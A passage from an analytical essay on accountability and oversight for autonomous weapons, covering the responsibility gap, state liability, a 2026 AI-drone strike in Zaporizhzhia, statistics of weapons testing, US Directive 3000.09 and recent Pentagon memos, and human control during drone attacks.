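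Civil law already has a broader idea of what people should foresee. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not exactly how it occurs. It concludes that those who deploy an AI system can't use its unpredictability as an excuse, because that unpredictability is part of the risk they should have foreseen. This would help victims who sue for compensation, but prosecutors couldn't rely on it to prove intent or knowledge.

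### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when an autonomous weapon does wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that such a gap can arise in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender, and asks who could be to blame.

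The programmers may have warned the army that an unlawful attack could happen. If the machine learns and chooses for itself, Sparrow argues, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, but it becomes less fair to blame him as the machine makes more of the choices. Punishing the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

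*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reaches a similar conclusion about the law. Someone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime is liable, but the report finds no adequate way to convict anyone if the weapon acts in a way its user didn't foresee. Victims who sue would also struggle, because American law gives the armed forces and their contractors broad protection, and few war victims can afford a case in a foreign court. Human Rights Watch recommends banning fully autonomous weapons.

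The usual reply is that people still make decisions they can be held responsible for. Castellanos-Jankiewicz links this view to the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who argued in 2013 that people remain responsible for deploying a weapon even if they don't control a particular strike. The commander who launches the drone decides whether it suits the location, and whoever writes the target profile decides what it may attack. Someone who lists ambulances as targets can't use the drone's independence after launch as a defence.

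This reply to Sparrow works well for the drones now in use. His aircraft had something like reasons of its own for bombing the column. A Molniya applies a description that engineers gave it, in a place that a planner chose, so the comparison with grown children doesn't fit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that human control is reduced to an illusion because jamming and the lack of a radio make it impossible to verify what a drone detected. But he confuses missing evidence, which makes guilt harder to prove, with a responsibility gap, in which nobody would be guilty even if all the evidence were available.

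Such a gap can still arise if different people each know only part of what matters. Suppose an engineer knows that a classifier sometimes mistakes grain trailers for rocket launchers, but not where the army will use it. The planner knows that a certain road is full of grain trailers at harvest time, but nobody has told him about the fault. The drones then destroy 20 trailers and kill their drivers. Only someone who knew what both the engineer and the planner knew would have had enough information to expect this, and a court can't convict either of them on the basis of their combined knowledge.

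An army could require engineers to report a drone's known faults, and a named officer to check each mission against those reports before signing off. If an engineer hid a fault or the officer signed without reading the report, there would be someone to blame. This wouldn't cover faults that nobody knew about.

Attacks without autonomous weapons can also leave gaps in responsibility. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building a few hundred metres away. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent inquiry. Sparrow could answer that a court might at least have examined the crew's state of mind. This is a real difference,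 but it did little for the victims.

### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. The ICRC explains that international law traditionally treats violations as the acts of states, so measures to stop them have to be directed at the state responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a war is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. Lawyers would have to show that the attack broke the law and that the state's forces launched it, but would not usually have to prove that any one person had a guilty mind.

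In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes treating serious violations of humanitarian law as "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as a factory poisoning a river, for which the wrongdoer has to pay compensation. States would be liable for war torts even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal courts would still deal with people who meant to do wrong.

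War torts could also make armies more careful. In the earlier example of 40 drones, an extra hour of work on the target profile cut the average number of wrong strikes from three to 0.3. If the state had to pay $200,000 for each wrong strike (an invented figure), the extra hour would cut the expected payout from $600,000 to $60,000. The army would have a strong financial reason to spend that hour, even if it didn't care about the victims.

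But a rich state might pay compensation and continue its unlawful attacks. Human Rights Watch argues that no-fault compensation is no substitute for accountability because it assigns no moral blame. Enforcement is probably the bigger obstacle. In 1996, more than seven years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, but it did not admit liability. A state still at war is even less likely to pay its enemy's citizens.

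States could recover some of the money from companies that supplied faulty software, or victims could sue those companies directly. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case follows alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, not drones, but a ruling could clarify what care an AI developer owes to strangers. It would not remove the protections American law gives military contractors.

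### When the nearest operator takes the blame

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but an inquiry may still blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash.

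A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Safety investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had neglected her job, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

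The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, because they had learned from Army policy to trust the system. An inquiry that blamed only the operator who confirmed a shot would have left that policy in place for the next crew.

An operator who nominally supervises a swarm of 100 drones may be blamed for 100 attacks, although nobody could have checked them all in time. Requiring a human in the loop can make this worse if commanders do not give that person enough time or information to refuse a strike. A fair inquiry would first establish whether the operator could have noticed the fault and stopped the strike. If not, it should investigate whoever decided that one person could supervise the swarm.

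### The Zaporizhzhia strike, person by person

No court has ruled on the strike of July 6, 2026, and the people who planned it have not been publicly identified. The analysis below is based on reported facts and is not a finding that anyone committed a crime.

Much depends on whether the petrol station was a lawful target. It could have been one if, for example, Ukrainian army vehicles refuelled there and destroying it offered a definite military advantage. No public account suggests this, but a prosecutor would have to rule it out.

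Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators chose only a category of target. A prosecutor who charged someone with directing an attack against a civilian object wouldn't need to answer that. Under the Rome Statute, that offence consists of aiming the attack, so it doesn't matter that the drone missed or that the planner had never heard of the people it killed. Murder would be harder to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show that the accused wanted somebody to die or was aware that somebody would, perhaps by arguing that blowing up propane tanks at a busy petrol station is almost bound to kill people.

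The developers decided what the drone could recognise. According to ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, a Czech news report, investigators found that the developers had trained it on civilian targets, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. To convict a developer of assisting the crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer supplied the software for the purpose of attacking civilian objects, or knowingly contributed to a group that intended to attack them. The defence would reply that armies also use fuel tanks and that somebody else sent the drone to a city. That argument would be much weaker if the developers helped to choose the targets, which is possible because the drones were experimental. An engineer who wrote only the navigation code would be much harder to convict.

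The case against the planner is probably the strongest, because the planner chose the station. The prosecutor would have to prove that the planner knew it was a civilian petrol station and meant to attack it. One set of coordinates could be a mistake, but that would be less believable if other missions had also been aimed at pumps and propane tanks, as Ukrainian officials claim. If the station was a lawful target, the prosecutor would instead have to show that the planner knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

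The soldier who launched the drone might have received it loaded, with a flight plan, and not known that the route ended at a petrol station. If he did know, and the order was manifestly unlawful, obeying it would be no defence. He may also be the easiest of the four for Ukraine to capture, because he works near the front, which would make him a likely moral crumple zone.

The commander could be liable for ordering the attack, or under Article 28 for failing to stop the planner and launcher. Command responsibility would work here because both are human subordinates who may have committed a crime. The prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew or should have known. Ukrainian authorities say that Russia had been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, so a local commander would have had about two months to learn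 what the drones were being sent to attack. Under the majority judgment in Bemba's appeal, the prosecutor would also have to identify a specific measure that the commander failed to take. Removing petrol stations from the missions, or propane tanks from the software, would have been simple and would hardly have disrupted other operations.

The ICC has used both routes, ordering and command responsibility, against very senior people. In June 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of its general staff, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The allegations include directing attacks at civilian objects. The judges could issue the warrants without knowing the names of everyone who launched a missile, although a conviction would require much more evidence. Both men remain at liberty. Russia is not a member of the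 ICC, but the court can try crimes committed in Ukraine.

Ukraine's own courts could also hear a case. The Prosecutor General's Office opens war-crime proceedings even over drone attacks that cause few casualties, such as one on the village of Pokrovske that injured a woman and damaged houses. ZMINA's *Ukraine investigates over 16,000 Russian drone strikes on civilians* shows how many cases investigators must divide their time among. No charge against a named person over the July 6 strike appears to be public.

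### What the evidence would be and who has it

A witness to an ordinary shooting may be able to say who fired and at whom. After an autonomous strike, investigators depend much more on records, and the army that launched the drone holds most of them.

| Record | What it could prove | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded orders and the mission file | Which place, time and kinds of target people chose | The unit that launched the drone |
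| Software version and labelled training pictures | What the drone could recognise, and who added each category | The developer, and partly the wreckage |
| Test results and fault reports | What the developer and commander knew about errors | The developer and the army |
| Onboard log and stored pictures | What the software selected and why the drone missed | The wreckage, if the drone saved them and they survived |
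| Serial numbers | Where the parts came from | The wreckage and the manufacturers |

The code and terrain images recovered in Zaporizhzhia show what the drone could do, but not who ordered the mission or what that person knew about the petrol station. Intercepted messages, captured documents or a defector might reveal that.

Piloted drones often leave better evidence of intent than autonomous ones. A United Nations commission concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. It drew partly on footage from Russian Telegram channels that showed what the pilots could see when they attacked. A drone without a radio sends no footage, and if it explodes as planned, it may destroy the only recording.

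Shared software could help a prosecutor, because the same target list in 30 wrecked drones looks much more like a policy than a mistake. But the appeal judges in The Hague limited the crimes for which Bemba could be convicted to one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. The joint opinion rejected "conviction by sample", which uses a few proven examples to stand for many more crimes. If one order sends out 100 drones, a prosecutor who wants a conviction for all 100 strikes has to prove each one. A shared version number can help link the strikes, but the prosecutor still needs other evidence that a particular building was civilian.

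Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each system to an identified person or organisation and checking its actions against legal rules while it runs. They are promoting their own design, but linking every action to a responsible person would address a real problem in a case like Zaporizhzhia. The register would do little for victims if only the attacking army could read it.

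Russia left the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones unencrypted, but it could easily encrypt the next ones. Investigators would then still be able to see that a drone had an Nvidia module and no antenna, but they would not have a list of what it had been trained to attack.

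## Tests, legal review and approval before use

An army that buys an encrypted drone can insist on reading its target list, which investigators may never see. It can also fly the drone at a test range, ask lawyers whether it is legal, limit where crews may use it, or send it back. These checks matter more for an autonomous weapon, because a fault that gets past them will be in every drone of that type, and there may be no one checking each target later.

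The US Department of Defense has one of the most detailed public procedures. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI rules, sets out who has to do what.

| Check | Who decides in the United States | On what evidence | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The armed service that wants the weapon; the chairman of the Joint Chiefs assesses the military need | The planned mission and the expected enemy | A bad target profile or threshold, before anyone builds it |
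| Testing | The service's testers; the Pentagon's head of operational testing oversees the biggest programmes | Trials, simulations and attempts to hack or fool the weapon | Software faults shared by every drone |
| Legal review | Military lawyers, in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel | Design, intended use and test results | Unlawful kinds of target; weapons too inaccurate for their intended use |
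| Senior approval | Three top officials, before development and again before use | All of the above, plus plans for training and monitoring | Risks that fall between the other checks |
| Training | The service, which certifies operators | Exercises | Use outside the conditions that testers tried |
| Review after a change | The service and testers; the top officials if the change is substantial | New tests and data from the field | Faults that an update introduces |

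### Errors that start in the requirement

Testers measure a weapon against its requirement, so they can easily miss an error in the requirement. If an army asks for a classifier that detects at least 95 per cent of military vehicles but forgets to limit false alarms, software that labels every vehicle on the road as military would pass.

Somebody also has to decide how many wrong strikes are tolerable. The directive requires developers to minimise failures, by which it means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, and whoever chooses one sets it for every strike the weapon makes.

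The Pentagon appears to handle this stage unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten can't represent more than 300. But the office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

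### What a clean test proves

Suppose a drone makes a wrong strike with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that testers see no wrong strike in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent or more would produce a clean record at most one time in 20. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

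| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong strikes this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, even zero, but the test can't show that. If testers see one wrong strike, they need about 474 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1 per cent bound.

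The last column of the table shows why reach makes testing more expensive. After *n* trials without a wrong strike, an army that plans *N* strikes can rule out an average of more than 3*N*/*n* wrong ones. To keep that figure to no more than three, it needs at least as many clean trials as it will make strikes. This is manageable for a missile that an army fires 50 times in a war, but a drone that it launches 100,000 times would need 100,000 trials. Testers can save money by flying drones without warheads and recording what they would have attacked, or by running the software on stored pictures.

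A trial is evidence of a drone's reliability only if the drone could have failed in it. Three hundred flights over an empty range cannot measure how often a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

A good test result on a laboratory machine doesn't carry over to the drone's onboard computer. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

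### Why 300 flights may count as 30

The formula assumes independent trials, and real trials often resemble one another. Suppose testers fly ten times at each of 30 sites. If weather and scenery largely decide whether the drone errs, the second flight at a site adds little to the first. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that the flights are worth is:

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

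Here *m* is the number of flights at each site, and *r* is the correlation between them, as in the earlier formula for shared errors. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 flights provide as much evidence as about 55 independent flights, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 5.5 per cent. If *r* is 1, they provide as much evidence as 30 independent flights, and the bound is 10 per cent.

Swarms are an extreme case. Three clean launches of 100 drones make 300 drone flights, but only three chances to see a fault that affects the whole swarm. With so few trials, 3/*n* is too crude. The exact formula puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 63 per cent, so the test can't rule out a swarm that fails more often than it works. A swarm that failed in half its launches would still have three clean launches in a row one time in eight.

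Testing a small swarm also leaves out most of the interactions in a large one. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might collide, jam each other's radios or chase the same target, while 100 drones form 4,950. The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which arises when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody designed, but it doesn't specify how many drones they must fly at once.

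An enemy also makes test results a less reliable guide to how a drone will perform in use, because the enemy will look for conditions that the tests didn't cover. American marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, Steckler notes, and China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in enemy algorithms. If a certain pattern of shadows makes a classifier detect a rocket launcher that isn't there, and the pattern occurs in one scene out of 10,000, then 3,000 ordinary trials would probably miss it. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on the roofs of many civilian lorries, and the drones would waste their warheads on the lorries and kill the drivers.

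The directive requires tests against adversaries who adapt, and testers can approximate this by paying a team to try to break the weapon. If the team finds no weakness in a month, testers still can't put a figure such as 1 per cent on the risk of failure, because nobody knows how many weaknesses there are or how hard the enemy will look for them.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, and reviews new weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

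The reviewer judges whether soldiers can lawfully use the weapon in the way the army intends, not whether a particular attack is lawful. The answer hardly depends on location for a rifle, but may depend almost entirely on it for an autonomous drone. In the invented example used earlier, the same classifier's choices were correct 98 per cent of the time where half the vehicles were military, but 49 per cent where one in 50 was. A lawyer can't learn this from the design alone and needs the test results. Often the sensible answer will be conditional, such as approving use against radars in open country but not in a town. That condition then has to reach the soldier who launches the drone, preferably as a boundary in the software.

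Neither Article 36 nor the directive sets an error rate above which a weapon is too indiscriminate to use, so two honest lawyers could reach different conclusions from the same test report.

Legal review can also catch a bad intention if somebody has written it into the software. Ukrainian specialists say the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone listed propane tanks among the objects to attack. A lawyer who read that list before the first flight could have asked what military purpose it served and where crews would use it. Those questions help only if the lawyer can refuse the people who wanted the tanks on the list. Article 36 binds Russia, but no Russian review of the drone appears to be public.

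### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that judgment means broader involvement in how, when, where and why soldiers use the weapon, not manual control of it. Someone who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target may therefore exercise enough judgment without seeing the target.

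The directive also requires controls that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The design must account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

For most autonomous weapons, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must confirm these points before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering in the review. The officials must then also see evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, training is ready, somebody will monitor the weapon in service, and engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

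Several groups of weapons are exempt, although they still need testing and legal review. Applied to some typical cases, the wording gives these results:

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that strikes only the target its operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| One hundred such drones under one operator who selects every target | No | The number of drones makes no difference |
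| Drone that searches an area for any tank | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | Supervised local defence against equipment is exempt |
| The same gun, if it may also select people | Yes | The exemption covers equipment only |
| Autonomous jammer used against enemy radars | No | It applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment |

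These exemptions depend on who selects the target, regardless of how much harm one fault could do. A bug in the tracking software of 10,000 drones with last-stage guidance could send many of them into the wrong building, and no under secretary would have had to approve the drones. The directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, because it isn't a weapon system. An army worried about amplification would also consider how many copies share the software and how many strikes could follow before anyone could stop them.

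The deputy secretary can waive senior approval in cases of "urgent military need". Outsiders know little about how often officials approve or reject weapons, or waive approval. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress should know more, because laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require the secretary to report each year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, and to notify Congress of waivers.

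### Training and renewed review

Before crews use a weapon, the service must certify that they understand its abilities and limits. This guards against using good software in conditions it wasn't trained for, such as sending a classifier trained on desert scenes over a snowy town. Commanders must also use the weapon in line with its testing and approval.

Strictly speaking, a classifier retrained in an update is a new product, and its count of clean trials restarts at zero. Andreas Hellander of Scaleout wants to release several versions within a day or operation, and nobody can fly 300 independent trials of each in that time.

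The latest version may also be worse than the previous one. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates another. When engineers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved so aggressively to avoid accidents that they caused more of them.

The directive requires renewed testing after changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Senior officials must approve the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved before. The directive doesn't define "substantially", though a working group can advise a service that asks.

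A series of small updates could escape a second review because no single update looks important. If each update changes how the classifier labels a different 2 per cent of objects, 20 updates would change 40 per cent of the labels. Comparing each update with the approved version, rather than with the previous one, would reveal the cumulative change.

Engineers can test every new version of the software in minutes on a large set of pictures that they kept out of training. If it selects none of 3,000 varied civilian vehicles as targets, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate for similar vehicles is no more than about 0.1 per cent. The test covers only the classifier, not navigation or the drone's behaviour when jammed. The set also loses its value if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes, because they are then fitting the software to those pictures.

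New Pentagon rules cover software updates written by AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 8, 2026, developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person has to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must also record which models and significant datasets went into the software. This record would help engineers find every drone with the same defect. Somebody still has to check that each drone received the right version, because a single missed update can do serious damage. Knight Capital lost $460 million after a technician failed to update one of eight servers.

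Monitoring a system after it enters service can reveal problems that tests missed, but three of the ten officials in the auditors' survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects. Monitoring a drone without a radio means sending another aircraft to look or recovering wreckage.

### The update due in September

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by September 3 and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have issued one without publishing it, since the law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change, but not the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the public standard.

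The memorandum gives reasons to expect both looser and stricter rules. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading of that definition would exclude a drone that nobody can observe or recall after launch, while a looser reading would allow it as long as someone examines the results later and corrects the next batch.

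A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) adds that the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after a serious accident there, so an enemy would have a motive to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing one. The enemy would then be choosing the conditions the weapons faced, so those conditions would not be a random sample.

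Congress may also write the review into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed doing so in June, along with test criteria and a database of failures and near misses. Only Congress could repeal such a statute, whereas a secretary can rewrite a directive. The House committee's version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain. The Pentagon's budget request that year would have cut the office of its head of operational testing by two-thirds, leaving far fewer people to do the additional checks that the Senate text gives that office.

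### The push for speed

Hegseth has cut review times most for counter-drone systems, the guns, missiles, jammers and other equipment that stop enemy drones. His September 28 memorandum bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the Pentagon's announcement.

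Ending repeat reviews is sensible when the second would examine the same evidence as the first, since rereading a test report adds no trials. But the memorandum also directs approvers to rely on one another's earlier decisions. If the first reviewer missed a fault, every service that accepts the result misses it too. The effect of the 10-day limit depends on when the count begins. The limit leaves enough time to read a complete file, but hardly any to order a new test if something in the file looks wrong.

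Refusing a request also now takes more work than approving it. Each rejection needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an approver doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under a corrected copy dated November 5, officials must also record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The corrected copy routes completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser and drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel.

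The memorandum doesn't cover attack drones or change the rules on operational use. It still matters for autonomy because supervised defensive weapons are the ones that most often go without senior approval, so the shortened checks may be the only checks they undergo.

Slow approval can also endanger soldiers, who may die at an undefended base while a counter-drone system awaits approval. Hegseth wrote that the department would not let "self-imposed restrictions" hold up its defence against drones, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Delays to attack drones can endanger their crews too. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. With it, a crew that needs ten drones to arrive would launch about 13 instead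 of 50 to 100, and spend much less time within range of enemy fire.

An army can at least compare the risk of delaying a weapon with the risk of fielding a faulty one. Suppose a new defensive gun would save two soldiers a month, and testers want three more months. Six soldiers would die during the wait whom the gun would have saved. If there is a one in five chance that the tests would uncover a fault that would kill 20 people, waiting would prevent four deaths on average, so the army should field the gun at once. But suppose the army can immediately install the gun in a mode where a person approves every shot, which gives three-quarters of the protection, and the fault affects only the automatic mode. Delaying only the automatic mode would then lead to 1.5 deaths and still prevent four on average. Hegseth's memorandum allows interim and conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable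 risk, so officials could approve a similar staged introduction.

The figures are invented, and real officials would have to guess at them. Deaths from delay are also easier to count than deaths prevented by testing, because attacks on undefended bases leave a record and prevented accidents don't.

Faster approval alone would not transform the American drone force, because testing and oversight are only two of the eight bottlenecks identified by Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. Others include immature technology, dependence on Chinese parts and a military culture in which the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. He recommends modernising testing and oversight rather than eliminating them, partly because soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust. That seems especially true of drones, since a widely reported accident with one model could make crews reluctant to use all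 the others.

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command raises the question of who will check drones before use. Hegseth announced it on September 30 as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. It should reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, though the memo's signatories write that the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't pass.

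Pentagon officials want the command to have powers like those of an armed service, including some over buying weapons. The 2023 directive requires the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which already buys its own equipment, to test weapons and arrange legal reviews. Other commands only have to use weapons as approved. Unless the updated directive gives the new command the same duty, it won't be clear who must test the weapons it buys, and because the command exists to field drones quickly, it will have little reason to take on that duty voluntarily.

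### Britain and Ukraine

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so a minister can shorten the procedure for legal reviews of weapons but can't abolish the duty to carry them out. Lawyers from the three armed services carry out the reviews at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, which does not buy weapons. They look at a weapon at several points during procurement, so they can object before the ministry has spent most of the money. Since 2024 the ministry has also required its main branches to appoint senior officers for the responsible use of AI. Britain has no close equivalent of the American rule for autonomous weapons as a class, which sends most of them to the same three officials twice. It normally keeps its legal reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its lawyers are stricter than American ones.

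Ukraine is bound by Article 36 too, but it is fighting for survival and has simplified the admission of new drones to service. Steckler describes firms that develop and test their products on the battlefield. A test range cannot fully reproduce the jamming and decoys at the front, or an enemy who adapts every week. Expensive American systems struggled there at first, and some firms succeeded after testing on the battlefield too.

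Testing drones in combat is a good way to learn whether they arrive, because crews notice when they don't, but a poor way to learn how often an autonomous drone picks the wrong target, since the drone may send nothing back and the enemy may hold the ground. Each trial is also a real attack. Article 36 applies as soon as a state starts to study or develop a weapon, so the legal review should come before the first such trial. Aero Center's Alexander Kokhanovskyy called the launch of ten drones near Bakhmut a test, and by his account it killed soldiers. No legal review of that launch appears to be public.

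## Human control during an attack and the proposed international rules

Tests and legal reviews end before launch, when nobody can know who will be near the target when the drone strikes. An army has four main ways to keep some control during the attack. A person can approve each strike, or watch the attack and send a command to stop it. Planners can set limits before launch, and engineers can make the drone turn back or shut down if it loses its radio link.

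| Control | Error it stops | Cost | What jamming does | What speed does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | A wrong target that the reviewer can recognise | Reviewers' time, and targets that escape in the meantime | The drone can't ask, so it doesn't strike | Reviewers rush, or targets get away |
| Supervision with a stop command | Repetition of a mistake that somebody has noticed | A steady link and a person who keeps paying attention | The stop command doesn't arrive, and the strikes go on | Strikes land before the person reacts |
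| Limits fixed before launch | Strikes outside the chosen area, period or target type, or beyond a set number | Real targets that lie outside the limits | Very little, unless false navigation signals put the drone in the wrong place | Very little, though people may enter the area after launch |
| Return or shutdown when the link is lost | Strikes that nobody can call off | Missions that fail because of a short interruption | The enemy can end the attack with a jammer | The drone may strike before it registers the loss |

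### Approval as a budget

Human approval can catch errors that a person can see, such as a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier, but each check takes time. If a check takes 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), one person needs ten minutes to check 20 targets. If the targets are trucks that will reach a forest in four minutes, that person can check only eight. The army can let the other 12 go, add two reviewers, or cut each check to 12 seconds. Shortening the checks is the easiest choice and the hardest to detect afterwards, because the log will still contain 20 approvals.

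Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera feeds for enemy equipment, can identify up to 12,000 items a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece about the lessons of the war. People still validate the targets. At 30 seconds each, this would take 100 hours a week, which three analysts could cover. But targets don't arrive evenly. If a tenth of them appeared during one hour of a Russian assault, it would take ten people the whole hour to check them.

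The Cipher Brief suggests capping the number of priority alerts each person receives and treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. The second idea is useful, but a high approval rate is ambiguous because an operator who approves everything may have stopped checking or may be using very accurate software. An army could find out which by planting test errors.

The people who approve attacks can also be killed, because they often have to stay within radio range of the front. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Ukraine wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, which would let them keep approving attacks while out of danger, but would also make every approval depend on a longer chain of communication links.

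### The stop command

Supervision takes much less work than approval if the software is usually right. It also limits how long an error shared across drones continues, but it gives much less protection to the error's first victim.

Suppose a drone takes eight seconds to hit a target after choosing it, and the supervisor needs two seconds to notice, four to judge the target and one to send the command to stop. She can stop one drone with a second to spare. If three drones choose targets at once, the other two will hit before she has looked at them. Designers could make each drone report its target and wait 20 seconds before attacking, which would let her check two or three, but a drone may lose a moving truck in that time.

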